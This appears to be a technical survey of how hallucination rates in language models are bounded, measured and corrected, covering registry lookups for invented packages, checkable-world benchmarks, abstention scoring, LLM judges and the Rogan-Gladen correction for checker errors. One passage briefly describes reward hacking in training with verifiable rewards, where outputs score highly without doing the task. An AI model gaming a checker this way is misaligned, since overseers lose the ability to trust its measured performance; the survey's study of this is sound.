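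Wrong numbers can be hard to spot because they are often close to the right ones. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave small models 16,991 multiplication problems to solve without tools. Qwen3.5-2B answered 56% correctly, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit still had the right parity (odd or even) 93% of the time. The other model families did not show this parity pattern.

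### A lower bound on errors

Kalai and colleagues' result that producing valid text is, in one sense, harder than recognising it applies to base models, meaning models that have had only their first round of training. With the correction terms included, the bound is:

err ≥ 2·err<sub>iiv</sub> − max|V<sub>c</sub>| / min|E<sub>c</sub>| − δ

The terms are as follows:

- V<sub>c</sub> is the set of valid responses to a prompt c, and E<sub>c</sub> is the set of plausible but wrong ones. The fraction divides the largest number of valid responses to any prompt by the smallest number of wrong ones.
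- err is the probability that the model produces a wrong response.
- err<sub>iiv</sub> is the error rate on a test called Is-It-Valid. Half the test items are valid responses from the training distribution, and half are wrong responses picked at random. A response counts as "valid" if the model would produce it with probability above 1/min|E<sub>c</sub>|, and as "invalid" otherwise.
- δ measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the training data at that threshold. Take all the responses above the threshold. δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the training distribution.

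The proof is easiest to follow with a single prompt, where the threshold is 1/|E|. It covers the two kinds of mistake on the test separately.

In one kind of mistake, the model produces a wrong response with probability above the threshold of 1/|E|. Each wrong response makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so mistakes of this kind add at least twice as much to err as to err<sub>iiv</sub>.

The other kind of misclassification is a valid response below the threshold. Suppose such responses make up a share b of the training distribution. They add b/2 to err<sub>iiv</sub>, because half the test examples come from that distribution. By the definition of δ, the model must give responses below the threshold a total probability of at least b − δ. Valid responses can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The remainder, at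 least b − |V|/|E| − δ, goes to wrong responses. Adding the contributions from both kinds gives the bound.

The exam problem with three slots has 12 valid schedules and 69 invalid ones, so the threshold is 1/69, or about 1.4%. If err<sub>iiv</sub> is 0.2, then err is at least 0.4 − 12/69 − δ, or about 0.23 − δ. If δ is near zero, at least about 23% of the model's schedules would contain a clash.

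The bound can be close to the true error rate or far below it. If a model produces all 81 schedules equally often, each has a probability of 1/81, which is below the threshold. The test then classes every schedule as invalid, so err<sub>iiv</sub> is 0.5 and δ is 0. The bound is 0.83 and the true error rate is 69/81, or 0.85. If a model instead ignores the clash C–D and produces each of the 18 schedules that respect the other clashes with equal probability, a third of its schedules are invalid. But the test misclassifies only 6 of the 69 invalid schedules, so err<sub>iiv</sub> is about 0.04, δ is 0 and the bound is negative. A negative bound gives no information, so a low err<sub>iiv</sub> does not mean that the model makes few errors.

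The fraction also makes the bound uninformative for some sets of prompts. A problem with four exams, three slots and only one clash has 54 valid schedules and 27 invalid ones. If a set includes this problem, the fraction is at least 54/27 = 2, and the bound cannot be positive because 2·err<sub>iiv</sub> is at most 2.

The bound is more useful when there are few valid responses and many wrong ones. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the fraction is only about 0.005. No pattern helps the model work out a birthday it has not seen. For facts like this, Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. An obscure book's ISBN is similar, because the book's title does not determine the number.

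### What the bound assumes

The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors and that users' prompts resemble those in training. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when these assumptions fail. They also argue that δ should be small in a base model. If δ were large, the model would fit the training data better if the probabilities above the threshold were all multiplied by the same factor and the full set were then rescaled to sum to one. The first round of training tends to make improvements of this kind.

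Later training can increase δ, which weakens the bound. In an extreme case, a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, and δ would be 1 if that answer never appeared in the training data. Kalai and colleagues therefore describe hallucinations as inevitable only for base models. They note that a system with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid hallucinating by answering "I don't know" to everything else. Whether later training encourages such answers depends partly on how evaluators score abstentions.

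Tools can also reduce errors without contradicting the theorem. For example, a program could test each schedule and have the model generate another until one passes. If the test is sound, no schedule with a clash reaches the user. The bound still applies to the released schedules, but their probabilities differ from those under the base model. Other tools help less. Kalai and colleagues note that a web search, for example, may not correct a miscalculation.

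### The first error on small problems

The bound concerns average error rates, which can hide failures on very simple inputs. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, proposes measuring the zero-error horizon. This is the largest n for which a model correctly answers every problem of size n or smaller, when the prompt is fixed and the model always chooses its most probable next token. For multiplication, the horizon is 126 if the model gets every product right when both factors are at most 126 but makes a mistake on a product whose larger factor is 127.

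Sato tested GPT-5.2 on four tasks without tools:

| Task | Measure of size | Horizon | An error at the next size | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two numbers | larger factor | 126 | 127 × 82 = 10,314 | 10,414 |
| Decide whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s | length | 4 | 11000 is odd | even |
| Decide whether parentheses balance | length | 10 | a string of 11 parentheses balances | it does not, as 11 is odd |
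| Find the fewest colours for a graph | number of vertices | 4 | a graph with five vertices and four edges needs 3 | 2 |

The model had answered all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 correctly. Its answer to 127 × 82, 10,314, looks right because it has the right length and only one wrong digit. Casting out nines, an old hand check, finds the mistake. Dividing 127 and 82 by nine leaves a remainder of 1 each time, so their product should also leave 1, but 10,314 leaves 0. Like the ISBN check digit, this test depends on every digit of the answer but misses some errors.

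Two models can have the same accuracy but different horizons. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B both got 98.6% of the products up to 99 × 99 right, but their horizons were 33 and 42. The horizon is less stable than accuracy, since a single mistake on a small problem can lower it sharply. It also varies with the prompt, and Qwen2.5-14B's horizon ranged from 26 to 43 across five wordings of the question. A model may therefore make mistakes on problems within its measured horizon when the wording changes.

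The multiplication prompt told the model to answer with only the integer, so it could not write out its working. However, Sato found in January 2026 that GPT-5.2-Thinking, which reasons before it answers, also often misjudged the parentheses when used through the web interface. A calculator could extend the multiplication horizon without limit, but only if the model used it every time and copied the result correctly. Sato notes that a model may do small multiplications itself and get them wrong.

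Measurements of newer models use different tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (April 2026) found that frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy when multiplying numbers of up to eight digits, and that every model failed at fifteen digits. These results don't show whether the models would get every three-digit product right.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, asked 126 model variants, without tools, to count repeated letters in longer and longer lists. Newer models often got further, but all of them eventually failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted accurately up to a certain length and then jumped to round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, even when the true count was far from them. Reasoning versions used several times as many tokens for little or no gain. About 95% of all responses still contained a valid number, so they would have passed a format check. Dai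 and Fan treated a length as reliable if the average error was below 5%, so a model could miscount a list of a hundred by one or two and still pass. Their limits are therefore not zero-error horizons.

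## How hallucination rates are computed from exact checks

A hallucination rate is one count divided by another, and exact checks only partly determine it. The evaluator also chooses the prompts, what to extract from each output, how many times to ask each question, and how to treat cases where the model declines to answer. These choices can change a rate severalfold or reverse the ranking of two models.

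### Looking up names in a registry

Invented software packages can be identified by checking package names against a public list. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, gave 16 models requests for Python and JavaScript code. About half the requests were popular questions from the forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. Fourteen models generated code in both languages and two only in Python. Each model produced 19,200 samples per language, for a total of 576,000.

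Extracting the package names is harder than looking them up, because an import statement names a module, and the module's name can differ from the package's. For example, Python programmers install scikit-learn but import sklearn. Spracklen and colleagues therefore collected names in three ways. They read the install commands in the output, though only 7% of outputs contained any. They showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code needed. They also repeated the original request and asked which packages the task would need. They counted any name missing from the registries' lists of 10 January 2024 as a hallucination.

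The rate is the number of invented package names divided by the number of names recommended. Across all models, 440,445 of 2.23 million names were invented, or 19.7%. Commercial models averaged 5.2% and open models 21.7%. Spracklen and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because an attacker may already have registered some of the invented names, and a lookup would count those names as real. Since few outputs contained an install command, most of the names must have come from the follow-up questions. The rate therefore describes the answers a developer gets to "what do I need to install?" better than it describes the generated code.

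Those models date from 2023 and 2024. In April 2026, Churilov ran the same prompts once each on five newer models and collected 199,840 outputs (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026). He took the package names directly from install commands and import statements, and in November he checked them against the live registries with two methods, in two rounds at least twelve hours apart. A name still counted as invented if the package appeared only after the model had named it. The rates ranged from 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model of the five, had a rate of 4.8%. The comparison with 2024 is approximate because the two studies obtained their package names differently.

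### Asking about a known state

Closed questions avoid the extraction problem. In *HalluWorld*, Liu and colleagues ask them about small worlds whose full state a program knows.

One group of tasks has 839 questions about 33 gridworlds, which are maps of squares with objects, doors and hazards such as fire. The program shows the model a map, either as a list of objects or as a picture made of text characters, and asks whether an object is present, how many there are, or what will happen after an action. For some questions, the correct answer is "can't determine". The program works out the correct answer from the state of the map and compares it with the model's answer.

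For chess, the program takes a position from a puzzle and plays 14 random legal moves, so the model is unlikely to have seen the resulting position. A chess engine supplies the answers to seven kinds of question, such as whether a piece is defended, with 50 positions for each kind. The 529 terminal questions are about recorded command-line sessions. GPT-5.4 wrote these questions using records of how the files had changed, and rated whether each one had a clear answer. Fixed rules score the responses, but the reference answers are less reliable than those for chess because a language model helped to make them.

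These are the shares of wrong answers from GPT-5.5, the best model overall in all three settings, with reasoning on:

| Type of question | Gridworld | Chess | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read something off the current state | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Remember earlier states | 5.9% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Work out causes or consequences | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Recognise that the answer is unknown | 0.1% | not asked | 23.1% |
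| Combine several sources | 2.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Overall | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |

The overall rate depends on how many questions of each type the benchmark contains. On the gridworlds, the overall rate is 9.3% for Kimi K2.6 and 12.6% for GPT-4o. Kimi's errors are concentrated in the questions about causes and consequences, where it was wrong 47.4% of the time. Weighting the five question types equally would reverse the order, with rates of 13.9% for Kimi and 13.6% for GPT-4o.

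Comparisons between models with and without reasoning need care because, by default, those with reasoning had 16,000 tokens to think with, while those without had to answer within 256. The hallucination rate here is 100% minus accuracy, so an unnecessary "can't determine" presumably counts as a hallucination, just as a false statement does.

### Answers computed by a solver

Engineering questions often have answers that can't be looked up but can be computed by a solver. For *PS-HalluBench*, Chowdhury, Rahman and Li (2026) wrote 200 questions about electrical power networks, 40 in each of five categories, and put them to ten models without tools. Python solvers computed the reference answers for the numerical questions and those about operating limits. A computed quantity is correct if it is within 2% of the solver's, so if the solver computes a power loss of 50 kW, any answer from 49 to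 51 kW is correct. An answer about where to connect generators must name exactly the right points on the network. A list of violated limits is incorrect if it omits a violated limit or includes one that wasn't violated.

The solver determines the reference answers, and two of the researchers graded all 2,000 responses against them without knowing which model had written each one. They agreed on 1,957 and settled the other 43 by discussion. This is a sensible way to grade free-form engineering answers, but it means that the benchmark is not entirely an exact check.

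The models answered 787 of the 2,000 correctly, or 39.35%. GPT-5.4 did best with 73.5%. On questions about violated limits, the ten models together answered only 21.75% correctly. Chowdhury and colleagues report correctness, not a hallucination rate. The other 60.65% can't all be called hallucination, because it includes slips in long calculations and answers that wrongly declared a question unanswerable.

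The abstention category has 19 answerable questions and 21 that lack an essential fact. The models handled 77.9% of the answerable questions correctly and 41.4% of the unanswerable ones. The category's overall score of 58.75% therefore depends largely on the mix of questions, and a benchmark with a larger share of unanswerable questions would have given the same models a lower score.

### Packages, claims and whole outputs

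Churilov counts hallucinations in two ways, and the five models rank differently under each. The last column below gives a third count, calculated from his figures, that excludes refusals (outputs in which the model declined or returned no usable code).

| Model | Invented names, share of package mentions | Outputs with an invented name, share of all outputs | The same, share of outputs that are not refusals |
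|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 2.37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 3.39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 3.69% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.71% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.14% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest hallucination rate per mention but the lowest per output, mainly because it refused 31.5% of the prompts. Excluding refusals moves its per-output rate to the middle of the ranking. That position may still be too favorable or too harsh, since the prompts it refused may differ from the ones it answered.

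The rate per output is lower here than the rate per package, even though a single invented name makes an output fail, because most of these outputs name few packages or none. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned roughly 30,000 packages in 39,969 outputs, and an output that mentions none can't contain an invented one.

Conversational answers contain more claims, and the effect is reversed for them. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 12.7% of the claims made by its o3 model were incorrect, and that 22.0% of its responses had at least one major incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The error rate for o3 was therefore a little under three times that of gpt-5-thinking per claim, and more than four times per response. The two measures differ in more than their unit, because only the response measure requires the error to be "major".

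For precision-critical outputs, the hallucination rate is usually best computed per output, since one bad import is enough to stop a program. The rate per name is still useful for studying attacks on package registries, because each invented name gives an attacker a separate opportunity.

### Repeated samples and lucky guesses

Suppose 5% of a model's outputs are invalid when each prompt is run once. The model might fail every time on 5% of the prompts, or 5% of the time on every prompt. A user who runs one prompt ten times has a 5% chance of seeing a failure in the first case and a 40% chance in the second. Distinguishing the two cases requires more than one sample per prompt.

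Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same invented name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%, so some errors are persistent and others are occasional. The test tracked only the original name, so a model may have invented a different one in the 39% of cases where the original never came back. The sample also leans towards persistent errors, since a prompt that fails often is more likely to have failed in the original run.

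Raising the temperature, which makes a model sample less probable tokens more often, also increased the hallucination rate for every model tested. Of the package names GPT-3.5 generated, 5.76% were hallucinated in the main experiment and 31.8% at its maximum temperature.

A model can also be right by luck. A random schedule for the exam problem with three slots is valid 12 times in 81, or 14.8% of the time. Suppose a model can solve a share k of such problems and assigns slots at random on the others. With g as the chance that a random answer is valid, the share of valid outputs is

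v = k + (1 − k)·g, which gives k = (v − g)/(1 − g).

If 70% of a model's schedules are valid and a random guess has a 14.8% chance of being valid, the share of problems the model can solve is k = (0.70 − 0.148)/(1 − 0.148), or about 65%. The model therefore failed to solve an estimated 35% of the problems, although only 30% of its outputs were invalid, because some of its guesses were valid by luck. The assumption of random guessing is crude, since a model that can't solve a problem will usually still avoid some of the clashes. The correction is useful for measuring the model's ability, but the rate at which users receive invalid schedules is still 30%, because a lucky schedule works just as well.

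Yes-or-no questions need the most caution because random guessing gets about half of them right. In *HalluWorld*, GPT-4o-mini answered 51.3% of the chess questions about the current board incorrectly. If those are all yes-or-no questions, random guessing would do about as well, and a hallucination rate of about 50% would mean the model had no ability to answer them.

### Confidence intervals

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks its designers might have used. Churilov gives each rate a 95% Wilson interval, which for a rate p measured on n independent tasks runs between the two values of

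(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 100 invalid outputs in 1,000 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 8.3% to 12.0%. The formula still works when a model makes no mistakes, whereas the usual textbook interval then has zero width. GPT-5.5 got all 50 of the chess questions about legal moves right, and the Wilson interval for its error rate runs from zero to 7.1%. Chowdhury and colleagues note that with 40 questions per category, a single model's score near 50% is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way.

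The formula assumes that the outputs are independent, but often they are not. Ten models answering the same hard question tend to fail together, as do ten samples from one model. Chowdhury and colleagues account for this with a bootstrap. 50,000 times, they resample the benchmark's questions with replacement, keeping all ten models' answers to each question together, and recompute the score. Their interval for the overall score is 36.0% to 42.7%. Treating the 2,000 responses as independent would have given roughly 37.2% to 41.5%, which is too narrow.

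A confidence interval based on sampling error doesn't account for mistakes in the check. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper used package lists from 2025 and counted some correct import statements as hallucinations because the module's name differed from the package's. For Claude Haiku 4.5, correcting the check lowered the number of invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions removed, 189 were import names of real packages and 51 referred to packages that had existed all along. The model's rate fell from 4.62% to 3.63%, a much larger change than the new figure's sampling error of about 0.2 percentage points. Correcting a rate for a checker's errors requires a separate calculation.

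### Three denominators

Suppose a model receives 1,000 tasks that all have a valid answer. It returns 700 valid outputs and 100 invalid ones, and declines the other 200. Three rates are in use:

- 100 out of all 1,000 tasks is 10%. This is how often someone who brings a task to the model receives an invalid output.
- 100 out of the 800 outputs is 12.5%. This is how often an output is invalid, given that there is one.
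- 100 out of the 300 tasks without a valid output is 33.3%. This is how often the model gives an invalid output, when it might have declined, on tasks it does not get right.

OpenAI's article on the work of Kalai and colleagues calculates its rate over all questions, as *HalluWorld* does. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) treats every incorrect answer as a hallucination and reports accuracy among answered questions, which is 100% minus the type of error rate represented by the 12.5%. Spracklen and colleagues similarly calculate their rate over recommended packages, so a model that recommends nothing adds nothing to the numerator or denominator.

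The 33.3% is the kind of figure reported by AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the hallucination rate as the proportion of incorrect guesses when the model does not know the answer. The page for the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives the formula as incorrect answers divided by the sum of incorrect answers, partial answers and questions not attempted. The formula only approximates the description, because a lucky guess counts as knowledge.

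OpenAI's article gives real figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly and abstained on 1%. The three denominators give:

| Wrong answers as a share of | The example above | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
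| all questions | 10% | 26% | 75% |
| questions answered | 12.5% | 54% | 76% |
| questions not answered correctly | 33.3% | 33% | 99% |

The newer model is only moderately better by the middle row, but far better by the other two. All three rows are correct, but it would be a mistake to read 33% as "a third of its answers are false", because more than half of the answers are false.

The share of invalid outputs among questions not answered correctly can also rise while a model improves. Suppose a second model returns 850 valid outputs and 75 invalid ones on the same 1,000 tasks, and declines the other 75. It has more valid outputs and fewer invalid ones than the model in the example, yet its rate by this measure is 75 out of 150, or 50%.

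The lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience v1.1, which is the share of wrong answers among questions a model did not answer correctly, is 4%, from Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11% and the highest net score, 54, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. These two numbers imply that Carbon answered about 59% of all questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly. Its wrong answers therefore make up about 5% of all questions, 11% of those it did not answer correctly and, if partial answers are rare, about 7% of those it attempted.

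If a model always declines to answer, its hallucination rate is zero by the first and last of these measures and undefined by the middle one. Readers need the counts of valid, invalid and declined responses to calculate whichever rate suits their purpose.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Accuracy counts a wrong answer the same as no answer. On SimpleQA, o4-mini has higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, 24% to 22%, despite making almost three times as many errors. Under this scoring, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. Two of the nine, IFEval and SWE-bench, use programs as checkers. IFEval tests whether a text follows instructions, and SWE-bench runs tests on changes to software.

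Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, tell the model what it is, and score the answers so that guessing below the threshold doesn't pay. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t).

This is positive exactly when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 for a threshold of 0.75, which is a misprint.)

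The model with 700 valid and 100 invalid outputs would score 600 at a threshold of 0.5, 400 at 0.75 and −200 at 0.9. At 0.9 it does worse than a model that declines everything, because only 87.5% of its outputs are valid and a positive score requires more than 90%. The score per task is the share of tasks answered × (accuracy on those tasks − t)/(1 − t), where t is the threshold. For this model at 0.9, that is 0.8 × (0.875 − 0.9)/0.1 = −0.2.

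Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prefer an equivalent version in which a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns t, because "abstaining earns 75% credit" is easier to follow than a penalty. They also tested a method for reducing hallucination in which each of four frontier models answered SimpleQA questions twice and abstained if the two answers were inconsistent. The number of errors fell for every model, but so did accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped the method.

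This proposal differs from older penalties by stating the rule in the prompt. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that retrieve documents before answering, deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.8, but doesn't tell the systems about the penalty. The test therefore measures how cautious a product is by default, but can't show whether it would become more cautious if asked.

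*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' study abstained more as the stated threshold t rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all of them scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. Moon's own experiments used 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. These models were reacting to the wording and hardly at all to the threshold, so an evaluator who saw only the rise in abstention would have wrongly concluded that they were following the threshold. Prompt wording can affect any hallucination rate that depends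 on the number of abstentions in the same way, so reports of such rates should include the exact prompt.

### When a language model does the judging

For most of what people ask language models, no registry or solver can check the answer. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measures hallucination in long answers about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation starts with one of 950 questions, and another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The tested model has to cite sources for its factual claims.

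For the first three subjects, a language model extracts individual claims from each answer. The judge, also a language model, checks five of them by searching the web and opening the sources, including PDFs. It decides whether the cited work exists and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either test is a hallucination. In one example, an answer cites a real paper on SimpleQA but describes the questions as time-sensitive, when the paper says their answers should not change over time. The rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of claims the system could extract and verify.

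For programming, the judge assesses each response as a whole, because it might otherwise reject a function that the response itself defines. It looks for packages, functions and arguments that don't exist. The headline figure averages the rates for four subjects, three measured per claim and programming measured per response. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average, 30.2%, compared with 60.0% without it. GPT-5.2-thinking with web search averaged 38.2%, but its programming rate was much lower than Claude's, at 15.8% of responses compared with 29.0%.

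Every step of this procedure can introduce errors that a lookup can't. The extractor may miss claims, the search may fail to find a source that exists, and the judge may misread what it finds. Fan and colleagues compared the judge with two people on about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The judge agreed with them on 97.0% of verdicts about whether the reference was right and 87.9% about whether the source supported the claim. The two people agreed with each other on 92.5% of the verdicts about support, so some of these questions have no clear answer even for a careful reader. A disagreement rate of 12% is large next to a hallucination rate of 30%, and ten answers in one subject are weak evidence of how the judge performs in the other three.

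HalluHard also defines hallucination differently from the exact benchmarks. It counts a true claim with the wrong citation as a hallucination, but excludes errors of reasoning, which *HalluWorld* includes. Claude Opus 4.5 without web search hallucinated in 25.7% of its programming responses on HalluHard, about ten times the share of outputs with invented packages that Churilov found for other Claude models. Much of that gap probably comes from the tasks. HalluHard also counts invented functions and arguments, and it covers less common languages such as Scala and Elixir. Its prompts include requests such as one for five Scala libraries that implement a particular networking protocol, where a model that can name only three must invent two or admit that it can't list five.

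## The argument for exact checking, and how checker errors change a rate

The main reason to measure hallucination on tasks that a program can check is that the program follows fixed rules. Anyone can inspect those rules, and the same output always gets the same verdict. A language model that judges answers can make a new mistake on every answer.

### Labels that come from rules

Liu and colleagues make the strongest case for exact checking in their paper on the definition of hallucination. Suppose a program holds the complete reference, such as a chess position, controls how much of it the model sees, and can work out whether any claim about it is true. The labels are then "defined by construction, rather than via another LLM or human annotator". In the exam problem, the list of clashes determines whether a schedule is valid, so two evaluators with the same list can't disagree. The program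 can also generate as many new problems as the evaluator wants, which makes it unlikely that a model has memorised the answers.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) makes a more cautious version of the argument. Its checkers are programs that test proposed counterexamples to mathematical statements. They take a median of 132 milliseconds, and when people reviewed 177 of their decisions, 97.7% were correct. The setup needs a language model only to build the checkers, which then stay fixed, so one audit is enough. The paper recommends such programs wherever an algorithm can settle the question, and language-model judges for everything else.

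In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems and is rewarded for outputs that a checker accepts. Reward hacking occurs when outputs score highly without doing the task. Gupta and Joshi cite a survey that presents this training method as effectively eliminating reward hacking, on the grounds that a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker. They also cite work on a training method called PRIME that describes exact matching against an answer key as unhackable.

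### Six premises

The share of outputs that a checker rejects is a hallucination rate only if all of these are true:

1. Every rejected output contains a hallucination, which depends on the definition.
2. The specification matches what the user asked for. A registrar who forgets to list a clash will get schedules that pass the check and still fail the students.
3. The check covers the whole requirement. A clash checker accepts a schedule that puts 300 students in a room for 50.
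4. The checker reads the answer correctly. A program that expects "3" may not recognise "the third slot".
5. The checker returns a verdict on every output, and the verdict is right.
6. The tasks represent the use for which someone quotes the rate.

Rules take human and model judgement out of the verdict, but writing the specification and choosing the tasks still require judgement. For the terminal questions in *HalluWorld*, Liu and colleagues kept only those that GPT-5.4 rated 5 out of 5 for clarity and at least 4 for difficulty. GPT-5.5's error rate of 5.9% is therefore its rate on questions that another model had rated as hard.

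### Tasks that a program can check

Open questions have no complete reference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using a limited one, such as a dated copy of Wikipedia. The evaluator then checks whether answers agree with that copy, which is a narrower question than whether they are true.

The choice of reference can greatly change the rate. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, gave four models the recent history of about 300 users per catalogue and asked for ten recommendations each. The share of recommended titles missing from the catalogue was 0.6% to 2.7% for films, 11.6% to 38.7% for local businesses and 49.3% to 61.0% for toys on Amazon. Ravikumar attributes this to models having memorised film titles, which appear all over the web, while most toys appear only on shopping pages. A rate measured on films would be a poor guide to how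 the same models recommend toys.

Rates also vary between tasks with strict rules. These are the overall shares of wrong answers in *HalluWorld* for four models with reasoning on:

| Model | Gridworld | Chess | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% |
| o3 | 6.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% |
| o4-mini | 7.4% | 5.7% | 14.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better than o3 on the gridworlds, but its error rate on chess was twelve times as high as o3's. Error rates can also change with the format of a single task. GPT-4o was wrong on 6.8% of the gridworld questions when it received the map as a list of objects, and on 13.6% when it received the map as a picture made of text characters.

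Requiring a checkable answer can also exclude the hardest problems. *MathConstraint* (2026) generates combinatorial problems and drops any that its solver can't settle within an hour. Existing software can solve the remaining problems, but someone might use a language model precisely because that software failed. Other choices make a benchmark harder than ordinary use. Liu and colleagues point out that automatic labels let a designer search for the settings in which models hallucinate most. This search is useful for finding weaknesses, but it inflates the hallucination rate.

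Checkable tasks may give a higher or a lower rate than other work, and it is hard to tell which. Developers train models on tasks that programs can grade, so models may be unusually good at them. But many of these tasks involve long calculations or many constraints, which ordinary requests often don't. Without evidence about the other tasks, the checkable ones put only loose limits on an overall rate. If a program can check 20% of a model's outputs and 5% of those contain a hallucination, the overall rate could be anywhere from 1%, if none of the other outputs contain one, to 81%, if they all do. The same arithmetic applies when a checker returns no verdict on some outputs. If it covers 80% of outputs and 5% of those are invalid, the rate for all outputs is between 4% and 24%.

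This is a serious problem for a claim such as "this model hallucinates 5% of the time", but much less serious for a claim about a particular precision-critical task. A developer who wants to know how often a model invents package names needs a rate for package names, measured on prompts like their own.

### From the rejection rate to the true rate

Let *h* be the true share of invalid outputs. The checker rejects a share 1 − *a* of the invalid outputs and, by mistake, a share *r* of the valid ones. The share of all outputs that it rejects is therefore

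q = h(1 − a) + (1 − h)r.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 5% are invalid, and the checker has a false acceptance rate of 1% and a false rejection rate of 10%. On average, it rejects 49.5 of the 50 invalid outputs and 95 of the 950 valid ones, for a total of 144.5. The measured rate of invalid outputs is therefore about 14.5%, nearly three times the true rate.

An evaluator who knows *a* and *r* can work backwards. Collecting the terms in *h* gives q = r + h(1 − a − r), so

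h = (q − r)/(1 − a − r).

In the example, this is (0.1445 − 0.10)/0.89 = 0.05, which recovers the true rate of 5%.

The formula comes from epidemiology. Rogan and Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). An invalid output corresponds to a person with the disease, and a rejection to a positive test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it to a study in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate study had found that the test is positive for 94.1% of infected people and negative for 96.9% of uninfected people. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimate from 5.3% to 2.4%.

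Researchers have begun to use the formula in language model evaluations, mostly those judged by another model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it and supply a confidence interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it to correct a GPT-5.4 judge that decided whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points. The judge correctly labelled 87.1% of similar pairs of points and 96.8% of dissimilar ones. With those error rates, the formula lowers an observed rate of 5% to 2.1% but leaves an observed rate of 20% at 20%.

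The 20% stays the same because the two kinds of mistake cancel there. The difference between the observed and true rates is

q − h = r − h(a + r),

which is zero when h = r/(a + r). The observed rate is too high if the true rate is below that point and too low if it is above. For the GPT-5.4 judge, *a* is 12.9% and *r* is 3.2%, so the errors cancel at 19.9%. For the checker in the example, with *a* at 1% and *r* at 10%, they cancel at 91%, so it overstates the invalid rate of any reasonably good model. Gupta and Joshi found that rules for matching answers mostly err by rejecting valid answers, and test suites by accepting invalid programs. Uncorrected hallucination rates will therefore tend to be too high for answers and too low for code.

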